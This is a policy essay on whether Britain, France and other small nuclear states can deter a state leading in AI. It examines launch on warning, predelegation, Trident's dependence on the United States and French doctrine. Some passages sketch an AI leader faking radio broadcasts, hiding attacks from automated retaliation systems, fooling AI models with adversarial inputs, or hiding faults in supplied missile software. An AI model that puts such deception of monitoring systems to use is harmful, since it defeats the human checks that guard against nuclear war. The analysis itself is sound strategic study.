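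Britain's peacetime posture may already give an attacker some of this time. A submarine at several days' notice to fire might not retaliate at once even if its orders arrived promptly. Gower writes that the prime minister can shorten that notice in secret during a crisis, but the order to do so has to reach the submarine before the attack begins.

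## Would launch on warning, predelegation or automatic retaliation restore deterrence?

A state that fears losing its weapons or its chain of command can change its rules for firing. Launch on warning means firing when sensors report an attack, before it lands, so that the attacker destroys empty silos and runways. Predelegation gives subordinates advance authority to launch if the leadership is dead or cut off. Automatic retaliation leaves the decision to a fixed procedure or a machine. In principle it protects against both losses, because a machine could react to a warning within seconds and would still work after the leadership was dead.

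New rules for launch on warning, predelegation or automatic retaliation would cost much less than a new submarine, and a government could adopt some of them in months. But all three policies make it easier to start a nuclear war by mistake.

### Ten minutes of warning

Pimpale estimates that a submarine-launched missile on a depressed trajectory, which is lower and flatter than usual, could cover 2,000 km in 10 minutes. A missile from another continent takes about 30. The table uses assumed times of two minutes for officers to check the warning, two to brief the leader, two to authenticate and send an order, and three for aircraft on alert to take off and get clear. These times, which total nine minutes, are guesses because governments do not publish theirs.

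| Attack | Minutes of warning | Minutes left to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missile, seen by satellite at launch | 30 | 21 |
| Depressed trajectory over 2,000 km, seen by satellite at launch | 10 | 1 |
| The same missile, seen only by radar | 7 | None (2 minutes too late) |

Radar cannot see over the horizon, so if the missile never rises above 150 km, a radar near the target first detects it about 1,400 km away, or seven minutes before impact. Britain depends on American satellites for earlier warning, which it could not count on if the United States were the attacker. France launched two small experimental warning satellites in 2009 but has no operational ones. AI could check the data faster, but it would not shorten the time an aircraft needs to take off.

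Launch on warning does little for a submarine at sea. Missiles aimed at Britain cannot destroy a boat that the attacker can't locate, so the boat gains nothing by firing before they land. If the attacker has located the boat, the only warning may be the sound of a torpedo a few minutes away. The crew would have to identify the sound, prepare the missiles and fire in that time, but British missiles are normally at several days' notice to fire. Giving the captain authority to fire on hearing a torpedo would also be reckless. When the British and French missile submarines collided in 2009, either crew might have mistaken the impact for an attack.

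France's aircraft benefit more because they can take off on warning without attacking anyone and return if the alarm is false. That gives France most of the protection of launch on warning without an irrevocable decision, though the pilot who took off from Orange by mistake in 1966 ignored the first calls to come back. This requires crews standing by and weapons already loaded. Israel could disperse its aircraft in the same way, but its land-based missiles cannot return after launch. If Israel stores their warheads separately, ten minutes would probably be too short to fit them.

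### The price of a false alarm

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that the alarm was false. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and he thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for rocket exhaust.

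A British officer could not dismiss a report of five missiles so easily. Five would be enough to hit the submarine base at Faslane, the nearby warhead store and the main command posts in London. A real attack on a small force might therefore look like a malfunction.

Suppose a state has one serious false alarm every five years, and its leader believes one alarm in twenty. The chance of a false launch is then 1 per cent a year. Over 30 years it is

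1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26 per cent.

If Britain, France and Israel all ran that risk independently, the chance of at least one mistaken launch within 30 years would be about 60 per cent. The underlying rates are invented, but they show how a small annual risk adds up.

The gain in deterrence would have to be large to justify this. If the yearly chance of a disarming attack were 0.5 per cent, a rule that prevented every such attack but carried a 1 per cent yearly chance of a false launch would double the risk of nuclear war. At those rates, only about one alarm in forty would be real, even if the sensors never missed an attack.

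If a crisis raises the chance of attack in a given week to 5 per cent and false alarms stay as rare as before, an alarm that week is about 93 per cent likely to be real. But false alarms may also become more common, because forces on both sides are moving about and an opponent or a third state may be feeding the sensors false data. Shanahan warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, which he expects to be strongest under the time pressure and stress of a crisis. An officer who had watched an AI system give the right answer for years might not overrule it the way Petrov overruled his satellites' warning.

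### The letters of last resort

Britain already uses a form of predelegation. Each new prime minister handwrites four identical letters, one for each missile submarine, on what to do in case of a nuclear attack. Il Post's *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026) describes the procedure. Military chiefs bring draft letters, which the prime minister can use or ignore. The finished letters go into a safe inside another safe on each submarine, and the navy destroys the previous prime minister's letters unopened.

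No government has published a letter, but accounts list the same four likely instructions: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or place the boat under an ally's command. Il Post mentions the United States or Canada as the ally, while Forces News mentions the United States or Australia.

The captain must first establish that Britain has no government left to give orders. According to The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews*, the crew uses several methods to listen for signals from different levels of the navy and the defence ministry. The historian Peter Hennessy, quoted in The Independent, says the final check is whether the *Today* programme is still on BBC Radio 4, and that the captain waits "a highly secret number of days". Arms Control Wonk (2007) also reports this check lasts several days. The blog Naval Gazing (2026)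 notes that the BBC had just closed Radio 4's long-wave service, so the navy may have changed this part of the procedure.

According to the encyclopedia article *Letters of last resort*, the captain of one of Britain's earlier Polaris submarines first opened a letter from the fleet commander that set the conditions for opening the prime minister's. Accounts of the present submarines do not mention a letter from the fleet commander.

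This arrangement suits a submarine because its crew can wait before acting. If a radio failure that could be mistaken for Britain's destruction had an even chance of ending each day, only about 3 per cent of such failures would last five days. A leader acting on a missile warning cannot wait in the same way for a mistake to become clear. A rogue officer could not use the letters to launch alone, because a launch requires several officers to cooperate.

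The letters would help most against an attacker that relied on killing the leadership. Suppose an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of sinking the boat on patrol and, if the boat survives, an 80 per cent chance of permanently preventing an order from reaching it. The attacker then has a 92 per cent chance of escaping retaliation, just above the 91 per cent threshold in the base case of Tan's formula. If the captain would certainly fire without an order, that chance falls to 60 per cent. But if the chance of sinking the boat is 95 per cent, predelegation only reduces the attacker's chance of escape from 99 to 95 per cent, because it makes no difference once the boat is sunk.

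It also works less well when the leadership is cut off but still alive. Il Post reports that a captain may open the letter only if an attack has killed both the prime minister and the person named to decide instead. If an AI leader blocked the launch orders but left the BBC on the air, the captain would have good reason not to open the safe. After destroying London, the AI leader could also imitate *Today* on the air with synthetic voices. The navy's encrypted messages would be much harder to fake, so they are a better test than a radio programme.

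France seems to rely more on succession than on letters. Authority passes down a list of people, the last of whom are secret, so a political leader stays in charge of the war and can decide to stop it. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), an analysis on an American website about North Korea, points out that under such arrangements a successor who wants to survive may choose not to retaliate. A French crew that needs a code from shore also could not act on a British-style letter unless the navy put the code on board, which would remove a safeguard against unauthorised launch.

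Pakistan's arrangements are harder to assess. A National Command Authority chaired by the prime minister formally controls its nuclear weapons, and officials say control would stay centralized in war. Analysts worry most about the short-range Nasr missile, which Pakistan built for use against advancing Indian troops. The missile's commanders might lose their weapons before a launch order arrived, which would create pressure to give them launch authority early. Outsiders do not know whether Pakistan has planned to do so.

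### How automatic were Perimeter and North Korea's law?

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called the "dead hand", went into service in 1985. According to Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, the system stayed off until the leadership switched it on in a crisis. A small crew in a deep bunker would then check whether it had lost contact with the high command and whether sensors had detected nuclear explosions. If both were true, the crew could launch rockets that would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but did not adopt it.

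Perimeter was therefore closer to predelegation with an automatic transmitter. Yarynich thought it made war less likely, because a leader unsure of a warning could switch the system on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. But the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, and it could not deter an attacker who did not know about it.

The conditions made an accidental launch less likely, because all of them had to be met at once and a crew had to be willing to fire. They also made retaliation less reliable, since an attacker could stop it by defeating any one of them. Even without such interference, if the activation order, the loss of contact and the sensor readings each registered correctly and independently in 95 per cent of real attacks, all three would do so in only 86 per cent.

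North Korea's opponents rehearse killing its leader, and its nuclear arsenal is small. In *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, Han (2026) estimates it at about 60 to 100 weapons. A law of September 2022 provides that if an attack endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" according to a plan decided in advance. In *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, Davenport (2022) interprets this as a warning that killing Kim Jong Un would not neutralise his weapons.

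"Automatically" probably means that commanders, not a computer, would fire the missiles. 38 North points out that the same law has a command organisation, appointed by Kim, assist him from decision to launch. It suggests that if Kim feared an imminent attack, he would give commanders a recorded or prearranged order, and they would then fire at assigned targets without reconsidering. That suits a dictator who does not trust his generals, but an attacker might doubt that the order would be carried out in the confusion of war. Kim might doubt it too, and fire early in a crisis before he lost the chance.

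In 2026 a revised constitution gave Kim the power to delegate the use of nuclear weapons to the Nuclear Forces Command. IBTimes UK's *Launch to Whom?* reported a new rule requiring an automatic strike, but the words it quoted come from the 2022 law. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) considers it highly probable that the constitution only makes existing plans public. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* suggests that Pyongyang may be decentralising command as it disperses its forces. The texts do not settle this, because an automatic order differs from delegated authority, under which somebody still chooses whether to fire.

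Fear of decapitation is probably part of the motive either way. Bulin, in *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, links the changes to the killing of Iran's supreme leader and about 40 military officials on 28 February 2026. The 2022 law, however, shows that the fear predates those killings.

### Why a weaker state might want a machine

Rendall and colleagues think automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. They draw on James Johnson's *AI and the Bomb* (2023) and cite the Soviet system as a precedent. Several governments have promised to keep people in control of launches, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear state would do so.

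Automation appeals to such states partly because it removes doubt about whether they would be willing to retaliate. Tan's formula gave a threshold of 91 per cent when the damage was ten times the value of the prize and the attempt cost a twentieth of it. The threshold fell to about 14 per cent if the attacker saw only a one-in-ten chance that a surviving crew would fire, and expected to keep the prize if it didn't. A machine that was sure to fire would bring the threshold back to 91 per cent. It also wouldn't depend on a trusted successor or a loyal general.

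But automatic retaliation only works if the machine can tell that an attack has happened, and an opponent with better AI is well placed to fool it. Rendall and colleagues cite extensive evidence that manipulation can mislead today's most advanced AI systems. An attacker can search for inputs that make a model give the wrong answer. The search is easier with a copy of the model, which the attacker would have if a middle power built its system on an openly available one. The designers would also have to train the system on simulations, because there are no recordings of a real nuclear war, and the AI leader could probably make better simulations than they could.

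The AI leader would not want to provoke a launch against itself, so it would try to conceal its attack from an automatic retaliation system by imitating routine radio traffic or hiding explosions among sensor faults. This deception could remove the deterrence that automation was meant to provide, while accidents and interference by third states could still set off a launch. Submarines are particularly poor places for such a system because they receive little information under water. The system would have to treat radio silence as evidence of an attack, but a broken antenna or a cyberattack could also cause silence.

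Human judgement is fallible too, and Rendall and colleagues grant that AI might make more rational decisions. But they add that AI short of superintelligence might miss things people grasp intuitively. A submarine captain can ask why the *Today* programme sounds slightly wrong, or why there was no crisis before the silence, even if the procedure doesn't include those questions.

For Britain, predelegation with a long wait gives the most deterrence for the least added danger, and it is largely in place. France could add to it by keeping some aircraft ready to disperse on warning. Launch on warning would add a large risk of accidents to a force that mostly does not need it. Full automation would depend on winning a contest of deception against the state with the AI advantage, which is best equipped to win it.

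The wait becomes a weakness if the AI leader has built a hunting force like the 1,000 long-range drones in the earlier search example, which would almost certainly detect the submarine within a week. A British government that expected such a force would want its captains to open the letter sooner. But if a radio failure has an even chance of ending each day, cutting the wait from five days to one would raise the share of failures that outlast the wait from 3 per cent to 50 per cent.

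## How long would Britain's deterrent last without American help?

All the missiles on British submarines are American. Britain can fire them without asking anyone, but it can't keep them working indefinitely on its own. UK Defence Journal's *What is Operational Independence, and Why is Trident Considered Operationally Independent* calls the freedom to fire "operational independence" and says it coexists with long-term reliance on American technology and support. If the United States were also the AI leader, Britain would depend on the state best able to hide a fault in what it supplies.

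### What Britain makes and what it gets from America

Britain builds its own submarines and nuclear warheads, trains the crews and runs the network that carries the prime minister's launch order. UK Defence Journal reports that the United States cannot lock out or veto a launch.

Britain's deterrent uses the Trident II D5 missile, made by Lockheed Martin. The US Navy stores British and American missiles in a common pool at Kings Bay in Georgia, where British submarines collect them. Chatham House's *The UK’s nuclear deterrent relies on US support* (2025) says the missiles must return to the United States for maintenance every few years. Britain has paid for the right to a number of missiles from the pool, but not to particular ones. Some writers call this leasing and others call it ownership. According to The Wire, no other nuclear state has such an arrangement.

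The United States also supplies many parts of the guidance system, and much of the software that turns a target's coordinates into instructions for the missile. Britain buys American aeroshells, the cones that protect warheads from the heat of re-entry. The Economist (2026) reports that Britain also relies on the United States for tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts a warhead's yield. Forces News' *Nato faces risk of nuclear gap if US support wanes* also lists test data and satellite communications. The submarines' reactor fuel depends on American supply too, although Centrum.cz's *Deset britských jaderných ponorek pluje na palivo z USA* reports that the British government is discussing making it at home again.

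The Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958, one of two agreements that cover most American help, lets the two governments share nuclear weapon designs and materials. Congress had cut Britain off in 1946 with the McMahon Act, and the historian Lawrence Freedman told the House of Commons Defence Committee (*The Indispensable Ally*, 2017) that Britain had to develop its own capability before cooperation could resume. The agreement does not compel either side to share. Dombey's *Britain's Nuclear Subservience* quotes a clause under which each side passes on weapon information when it "determines that the communication of such information is necessary" to improve the other's weapons. The two governments extended the agreement indefinitely in 2024, and Chatham House notes that its terms make it difficult to end.

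The Polaris Sales Agreement of 1963 covers the missiles. At Nassau in December 1962, President Kennedy and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, had agreed that Britain could buy American Polaris missiles and use them with its own submarines and warheads. De Gaulle turned down the same offer because he did not trust the United States. Britain and the United States extended the agreement to Trident in 1982.

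### What would fail first

The table gives a likely order of events if the United States ended all help on a single day. The order is an inference from how the force works, because Britain does not publish its stocks of spare parts or tritium.

| When | What Britain would lose | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Nothing it needs in order to fire | The submarine on patrol is as dangerous as before |
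| First year | Missiles from Kings Bay, the American test range, technical advice | A submarine leaving refit has no missiles unless the navy takes them from another |
| One to five years | Missile servicing, and fresh tritium once stocks run out | Missiles pass their service dates and confidence in them falls |
| Five to ten years | Spare parts for guidance and launch equipment | Fewer missiles work, and continuous patrols may end |
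| 2030s | Aeroshells for the next warhead | Britain keeps its old warheads for longer or designs its own aeroshell |
| Early 2040s | The missile itself, at the end of its planned life | No deterrent without a replacement |

Tritium is the easiest of these to calculate. Tritium decays by half every 12.3 years, so a warhead would lose about a quarter of its supply in five years and 43 per cent in ten. A modern warhead with too little tritium may produce only a small part of its intended yield. Designers allow some margin, but the size of that margin is secret.

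The best-known estimate is far more pessimistic than this table. The Trident Commission, an inquiry that the think tank BASIC organised between 2011 and 2014, considered what would happen if the United States withdrew all cooperation. It concluded that the British capability would probably have "a life expectancy measured in months rather than years", according to a news report preserved by News Sniffer. The commission itself recommended keeping the deterrent, BBC News' *Keeping Trident nuclear weapons 'in UK's national interest'* (2014) reports. BASIC's *The Trident Commission* lists two former defence secretaries and a former chief of the defence staff among its eight members.

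UK Defence Journal puts the time at "several years—perhaps a decade or more", citing stockpiles, spare parts and trained staff. An expert quoted in The Times' *UK urged to prepare for Donald Trump halting Trident partnership* (2025) also thought Britain would have plenty of missiles in reserve for a time. But Reaction, a British news site, reports that Britain has no stockpile beyond the missiles it has deployed, and that the rest are in the US state of Georgia. If so, the only reserve is the missiles aboard British submarines that are not on patrol, perhaps one or two loads of eight.

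Much of the disagreement is about what "last" means. Continuous patrols with missiles certified as reliable could run into trouble within months if American engineers stopped answering questions. Britain would keep the ability to launch a dangerous nuclear attack for much longer. The next table assumes that a submarine carries eight missiles with five warheads each, that missiles fail independently, and that the target's defences stop 90 per cent of warheads.

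| Chance that each missile works | Average number of warheads launched | Chance that at least one gets past the defences |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36 | 97% |
| 50% | 20 | 84% |
| 25% | 10 | 58% |
| 10% | 4 | 28% |

Even with missile reliability of 50 per cent, which would be very poor for a new missile, an attacker would have only a 16 per cent chance of escaping retaliation, far below the 91 per cent threshold in the base case of Tan's formula. At 10 per cent reliability, that chance would rise to 72 per cent. If the attacker also had a 75 per cent chance of sinking the submarine before it fired, its overall chance of escape would be about 93 per cent, just above the threshold. Neglect of the missiles would therefore matter most against an AI leader that already had good defences and a good chance of finding the submarine.

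Missiles of the same age and design could also fail for the same reason, which would make the table too optimistic. Still, "several years" is the more believable estimate of how long Britain could threaten terrible damage. The commission's "months" is plausible only as an estimate of how long the force would stay in full working order, or if Britain's stocks are much smaller than its defenders believe.

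Britain could try to keep its Trident missiles usable by servicing them itself. It serviced its Polaris missiles at Coulport, near Faslane, but sent the Trident work to Kings Bay to save money. A former official told The Economist that building a similar facility in Britain now would be "extraordinarily expensive". The facility would also need American manuals, test equipment and parts, so it would be much easier to set up while the two countries were still on good terms.

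### Pressure without a break

Washington could get much of the benefit of a cut-off without carrying one out. It could delay servicing, raise prices or hold back a component while it negotiated over trade or troops. Chatham House warns that the United States might ignore the 1958 agreement, or threaten to, as leverage.

As the timeline shows, a threat to stop servicing would take effect slowly, and Britain could use the time to look for other suppliers. The pressure would be greatest when Britain had to commit to new equipment, most clearly its next warhead, Astraea. *UK confirms new Astraea nuclear warhead progressing* (West, 2025) reports that Britain is designing and making Astraea itself, to replace its Holbrook warhead in the 2030s. But Astraea shares the Mk7 aeroshell and other non-nuclear parts with the W93, a new American warhead. If the W93 ran late, or Washington withheld the aeroshell,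 Britain could have a finished warhead and no way to deliver it.

Dombey argues that Britain is replacing its Holbrook warhead only because the US Navy wants a new warhead, and he urges Britain to pull out of buying the W93. Britain is building its own warhead to fit shared parts, so it isn't quite buying the W93. Dombey is right that the American timetable constrains the British one, but officials also say Holbrook will reach the end of its working life in the 2030s.

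Opinions differ on how likely such pressure is. Franklin Miller, a former American official who helped negotiate the sale of Trident, told the Defence Committee in 2017 that he saw no possibility that Washington would reduce its cooperation with Britain. He thought the relationship was based on shared interests and on people embedded in each other's institutions. Phillips O'Brien, a historian at the same hearing, replied that every American administration does what it believes is in the national interest, and that Britain has no special claim. Dombey quotes a more recent warning from David Manning, a former British ambassador to Washington, who found it "very difficult to imagine" how Britain would defend itself if the Trump administration ended nuclear cooperation.

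A large American lead in AI would probably weaken Britain's bargaining position. The Economist notes that American weapons laboratories have long welcomed technical advice from their British counterparts. If AI did most of the design work, that advice would be worth less, and Washington would lose less by withholding its own help. Britain would still offer things that software cannot replace, such as bases, patrol aircraft and a second government able to order a nuclear strike on behalf of NATO.

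### Could the supplier hide a fault?

There is no public evidence that the United States has an off-switch for British missiles. Dan Plesch's *The Future of Britain's WMD*, published by the Foreign Policy Centre, argues that Britain does not have an independent nuclear weapon at all. Its argument is about Britain's dependence on the United States as a supplier, which does not imply that the United States has tampered with the missiles.

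Hidden tampering would still be easier for a supplier than for an outside hacker. An outsider has to break into the system and rehearse the attack on an imperfect model. An American agency could work with the makers of the real missile, study the original code and test a change on identical equipment. If it had far better AI than Britain, it could search for a change that looked like an ordinary programming mistake and took effect only under rare conditions.

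The shared missile pool gives Britain some protection. A fault in every missile would endanger the US Navy's own deterrent, so any tampering would have to affect British missiles alone. Malicious code might activate only when connected to British launch equipment, or someone might swap a part just before the handover. Such methods would involve more people who might talk and leave more traces that an inspector might find. Discovery would also alarm other countries that buy American weapons.

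Test firings could not reliably show whether Britain's Trident missiles had been tampered with. A test missile carries equipment that a missile on patrol does not, so malicious software could recognise a test and behave normally. A failed test would not prove tampering either. Britain rarely fires a Trident, and its last two tests failed, in 2016 and 2024. *The second failed Trident test* (Dorman, 2024) notes the speculation that followed when the defence secretary confirmed the more recent failure, which The Economist attributes to a problem with the American test kit.

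Inspection has a similar weakness, because a customer less capable than its supplier learns little from finding no faults. To use invented figures, suppose British officials think there is a 2 per cent chance of a hidden fault, and their inspectors would find half of all such faults. A clean inspection would lower the chance to about 1 per cent. If better AI let the supplier hide its work so well that inspectors found only one fault in ten, the chance would fall only to about 1.8 per cent.

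Outsiders know even less, because they cannot examine the code, the chips or the maintenance records, and an official who found a fault would have strong reasons to keep it secret. Outsiders also could not tell whether a denial from London or Washington was true. They can say only that tampering is technically possible, that it would be risky for the United States, and that no one has shown it has happened.

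Russia could not safely attack Britain just because the United States might have disabled British missiles. That possibility therefore weakens Britain's deterrent mainly against the United States itself.

### The argument in 2026

In March 2026 Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, told Parliament that Britain had to choose between leasing new missiles on the US president's terms and building its own. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, replied that Davey did not know what his plan would cost or how it would work. The Liberal Democrats' *Britain’s nuclear deterrent depends on Trump. It’s time to change that* sets out the plan. Britain would first learn to service Trident at home, then have British-made missiles ready when Trident needs replacing in 2042. The party expects to spend "billions over the next two decades" and points out that France already makes its own missiles.

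The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy (2026), made up of MPs and peers, published its report the same month. According to Middle East Eye (2026), it found that Britain still has "strategic dependencies" on the United States in nuclear weapons, intelligence and conventional defence. JOE, a British news site, reports that the committee told the government to plan to reduce this dependence, and listed Trident maintenance among the arrangements at risk. The committee's advice is more cautious than Davey's because it asks for a plan without choosing a missile.

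Jamie Kwong, a nuclear policy analyst, made the opposite case in June in *Don't abandon the US-UK nuclear relationship* (Kwong, 2026). Kwong addressed Washington as well as London and warned American readers not to underestimate what their country gets from the relationship. Miller gave an example in 2017, saying that British forces were covering gaps against Russian submarines that a smaller US Navy could no longer fill. If Washington values this help, it has a reason to keep servicing the missiles, but only as long as each administration sees its interests in the same way.

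Britain has relied on Trident alone for its nuclear deterrent since it retired its WE177 bomb in the late 1990s (Willett, *UK considering second nuclear system to bolster European deterrence*). The F-35A aircraft it is buying will not give it a second system of its own, because the United States will control their bombs. Wyn Bowen of King's College London wants Britain to have a lower-yield nuclear weapon of its own alongside Trident. He argues in *The UK's return to 'the sub-strategic nuclear game'* that this would make Britain more credible as a separate centre of nuclear decisions within NATO. It could also mean Britain no longer relied entirely on submarines, which a state leading in AI might learn to find. But if F-35s carried the weapon, Britain would still depend on American software and spare parts for the aircraft.

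Chatham House opposes new nuclear weapons of this kind because of their cost and the danger of escalation. It would rather Britain spent money on conventional forces and on the docks that keep its current submarines working.

| Option | Cost | Time | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service Trident in Britain | High, but no published figure | No published estimate | American parts and software |
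| A sovereign replacement for Trident | Up to £120 billion, with running costs up to 50 per cent higher | 15 to 25 years | Least |
| French missiles in British submarines | No published figure | Perhaps quicker than a British missile, if they can be made to fit | France |
| Nuclear cruise missiles on attack submarines | More than replacing Trident like for like | 24 years for the warhead | Depends on the missile |
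| A British air-launched weapon | No published figure | No published estimate | The United States, if it flies on the F-35 |

The £120 billion figure comes from a Policy Exchange paper by Lord West, a former head of the Royal Navy, which Forces News summarises. It is eight times what the government plans to spend on its warhead programme during this Parliament. The cruise missile estimates come from a 2013 government review, which the Arms Control Association describes. The review found that the missile's warhead would take so long to develop that Britain would have to build two new missile submarines to cover the gap.

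The Liberal Democrats' timetable is also tight by Lord West's estimate. A programme begun in 2026 would deliver between 2041 and 2051, so only the quickest version would be ready by 2042. If an open break left Trident working for five to ten years, Britain could be without a reliable missile for five to twenty years. The cheapest protection is therefore to stock spare parts and tritium and learn to service the missiles while the United States is still willing to help.

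The government has chosen to stay with Trident. Britain changed its prime minister and defence secretary in July 2026 (Thomas, *UK Government makes history with new Defence Secretary*, 2026), but the policy has continued. *Britain commits £15 billion to sovereign nuclear warhead programme* (Defence Industry Europe, 2026) confirmed in August that the Astraea warhead would remain compatible with the American missile. Andy Burnham's government has put its new money into submarines and the yards that repair them. It announced £8.4 billion for the submarine programme in July (Prime Minister's Office, *Burnham drives defence to deliver security and growth in every postcode*, 2026) and a maintenance contract with Babcock, a British company, in November (Ministry of Defence, *Major £8 billion investment to upgrade UK nuclear submarine availability*).

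The contract addresses slow submarine maintenance, a weakness unrelated to American help. HMS *Vengeance* returned in November from a record seven-month deployment, and Wingate's *Streeting unveils £8bn deal to get nuclear submarines back to sea faster* attributes the longer deployments to overrunning refits of an ageing fleet. There are signs of improvement. Rzeczpospolita's *Wielka Brytania wysyła sygnał swoim wrogom. Atomowe okręty wyszły w morze* reported in October that three of the four missile submarines were at sea at once, although one was probably on trials and another was preparing to take over the patrol. Britain could lose its continuous patrol if too few submarines are fit to sail, even if the United States services every missile on time.

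## Can a small nuclear state deter its own powerful ally?

Trident's dependence on American servicing would matter most in a dispute with the United States. France began preparing for that possibility in the 1960s, when de Gaulle decided that French nuclear weapons should have no named enemy.

A government has practical reasons to leave the enemy unnamed. Alliances can collapse within the working life of a missile submarine, and naming no one avoids insulting a country whose help the government still needs. The French call this policy *défense tous azimuts*, or defence in all directions.

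### From Ailleret to Macron

In January 1967 de Gaulle came back angry from his yearly inspection of France's military colleges, where future commanders had treated nuclear weapons as heavier artillery. According to Theatrum Belli's *La sanctuarisation du territoire national par l'atome*, he responded with a directive on the forces France should build by 1980. The most important was a thermonuclear force that could strike anywhere on earth and do irreparable damage to any one of the largest states, a description that covered the United States as well as the Soviet Union.

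Only members of the senior military councils saw the directive, so General Charles Ailleret, the chief of the defence staff, had the job of making its ideas public, which he did in the *Revue de Défense nationale* in December 1967. His title contrasted a "directed" defence with one in all directions, and the drawing above it showed thunderbolts flying out from France on every side. Ailleret argued that France could not know who would threaten it a generation later and so should not build its force around an enemy chosen in advance. *Un ultimo aspecto de la estrategia francesa*, a Spanish commentary on the article, ranks Ailleret third in French defence, after de Gaulle and the armed forces minister.

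The article caused an outcry, especially among officers, and de Gaulle defended the idea himself in January 1968. According to notes taken by several listeners, he asked who would govern the United States in twenty years, and under what system. He asked the same about the Soviet Union, Germany, Japan and China. His model was Vauban, the engineer who fortified all of France's frontiers under Louis XIV.

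France could not yet carry out such a policy in 1968. Its nuclear force consisted of bombers suited to reaching the western Soviet Union, and its first missile submarine did not go on patrol until 1972.

Ailleret died in an air crash in March 1968, and Soviet troops occupied Czechoslovakia that August. His successor, Michel Fourquet, went back to planning against an enemy from the east, and his *Emploi des différents systèmes de forces* (1969) explained how France's conventional and nuclear forces would work together against it. The change affected war plans more than the principle of independence. Pierre Messmer, the armed forces minister, had told the Assemblée nationale that France's first principle was to protect its territory and independence, and its second to honour its international commitments.

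Later presidents kept the idea of a force without a fixed enemy, including, according to Theatrum Belli, François Mitterrand, who had criticised it for years before he took office. Jacques Chirac added more selective strikes on any potential enemy's centres of power. France also refuses to define the "vital interests" it would use nuclear weapons to protect. The view that events outside France can affect those interests goes back to the 1972 defence White Paper, according to Fayet (2026) in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen*.

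In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron* (2 March 2026), Macron made a claim very close to de Gaulle's directive. He said that if France used its arsenal, "no state, however powerful, could shield itself from it" (translation from the Los Angeles Times, *Macron says France will allow temporary deployment of nuclear-armed jets*). He added that no state, however vast, would recover.

Missile defences could protect a state that leads in AI from ruin long before they could protect it from serious harm. Even a defence that stopped 90 per cent of a French submarine's warheads would let about eight through. Those eight could kill millions of people, but a country the size of the United States might well recover.

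Macron did not say he had the United States in mind. He mentioned its planned Golden Dome defences alongside Russian and Chinese ones, and promised that French weapons would protect the country from "all blackmail". But he thanked Washington for its part in defending Europe and said France had been fully open with it about the new policy. *Macron adds European flavour to French deterrence* (2026), from the Estonian research centre ICDS, describes Europe as preparing for uncertainty "from the east and the west". Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) calls the speech an update of Gaullist policy.

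### Israel and the war of 1973

Some regional powers also use a few nuclear weapons to get a superpower, usually the United States, to step in on their behalf, the political scientist Vipin Narang told MIT News. He calls this a catalytic posture and gives Israel in the 1970s and Pakistan in the late 1980s as examples. It is one of three postures in his book *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era*, according to Arms Control Wonk (2015). The others are assured retaliation, which relies on a second strike, and asymmetric escalation, which relies on threatening to use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack.

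When a state with a catalytic posture is losing a conventional war, it lets its patron see it preparing nuclear weapons. The patron does not want a nuclear explosion in a region it cares about, so it sends arms or forces a ceasefire. The arsenal can be small, crude and undeclared, because it only has to alarm the patron.

The best-known example is the war of October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel and did well at first. In the popular account, Israel readied its nuclear-capable Jericho missiles where American intelligence would notice, and President Nixon then ordered a huge airlift of arms. Former American officials have recalled signs that the missiles were on alert, but Israel's motive is disputed, and an alert could have been an ordinary precaution. Arnan Azaryahu, an aide to an Israeli minister, told the historian Avner Cohen that the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, proposed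 preparing a nuclear demonstration early in the war and that the prime minister, Golda Meir, refused. The Soviet Union was also already flying arms to Egypt and Syria, which gave Nixon another reason to act. The evidence supports the view that worry about Israeli nuclear use influenced the airlift, but not that it was the main cause.

Israel's nuclear weapons had not prevented Egypt and Syria from attacking in 1973. Paul Avey uses the war as a case in his research on why states without nuclear weapons confront states that have them. A roundtable on his book in the Texas National Security Review credits him with showing that the weaker side can have an advantage in such disputes. A War on the Rocks reviewer is less convinced. Israel had only recently acquired its weapons, and Avey does not rule out that a taboo on using them gave its enemies confidence. Egypt and Syria were also fighting mainly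 for land they had lost in 1967, so an Israeli nuclear threat would have been hard to believe unless they went much further.

The weapons also did not free Israel from American pressure. By the end of the 1973 war, Israeli troops had surrounded Egypt's Third Army, and the United States made Israel let supplies through. Israel needed American arms, and its survival did not depend on what happened to the Third Army.

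A nuclear posture designed to make a patron come to a small state's aid is useless for deterring that patron. It may also become dangerous if the patron leads in AI, because a patron that knew where the small state's warheads were could respond to a nuclear alert by seizing or destroying them instead of sending help.

### A plan for dealing with an AI leader

Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, published an essay in 2026 on how middle powers could avoid being at an AI leader's mercy. The essay assumes that American companies will probably build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and that the United States could eventually produce, for example, 99 per cent of the world's output. Its plan relies on the United States needing allies in its race with China.

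In the first stage, middle powers support American foreign policy, host data centres and invest in AI companies. In return they ask for the same commercial terms as American firms and comparable access for their armed forces. They also build a relationship with China for leverage, so that if Washington cut them off from its AI, they could sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Forethought suggests agreed ways to disable American data centres as a later safeguard.

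Under the plan, middle powers would also keep a second-strike capability. "The point isn't to use it," the essay says, but to have more leverage in the second stage. The middle powers would then demand that American superintelligence be built to refuse any order to attack them or take away their sovereignty, though the United States could still grow far richer than everyone else.

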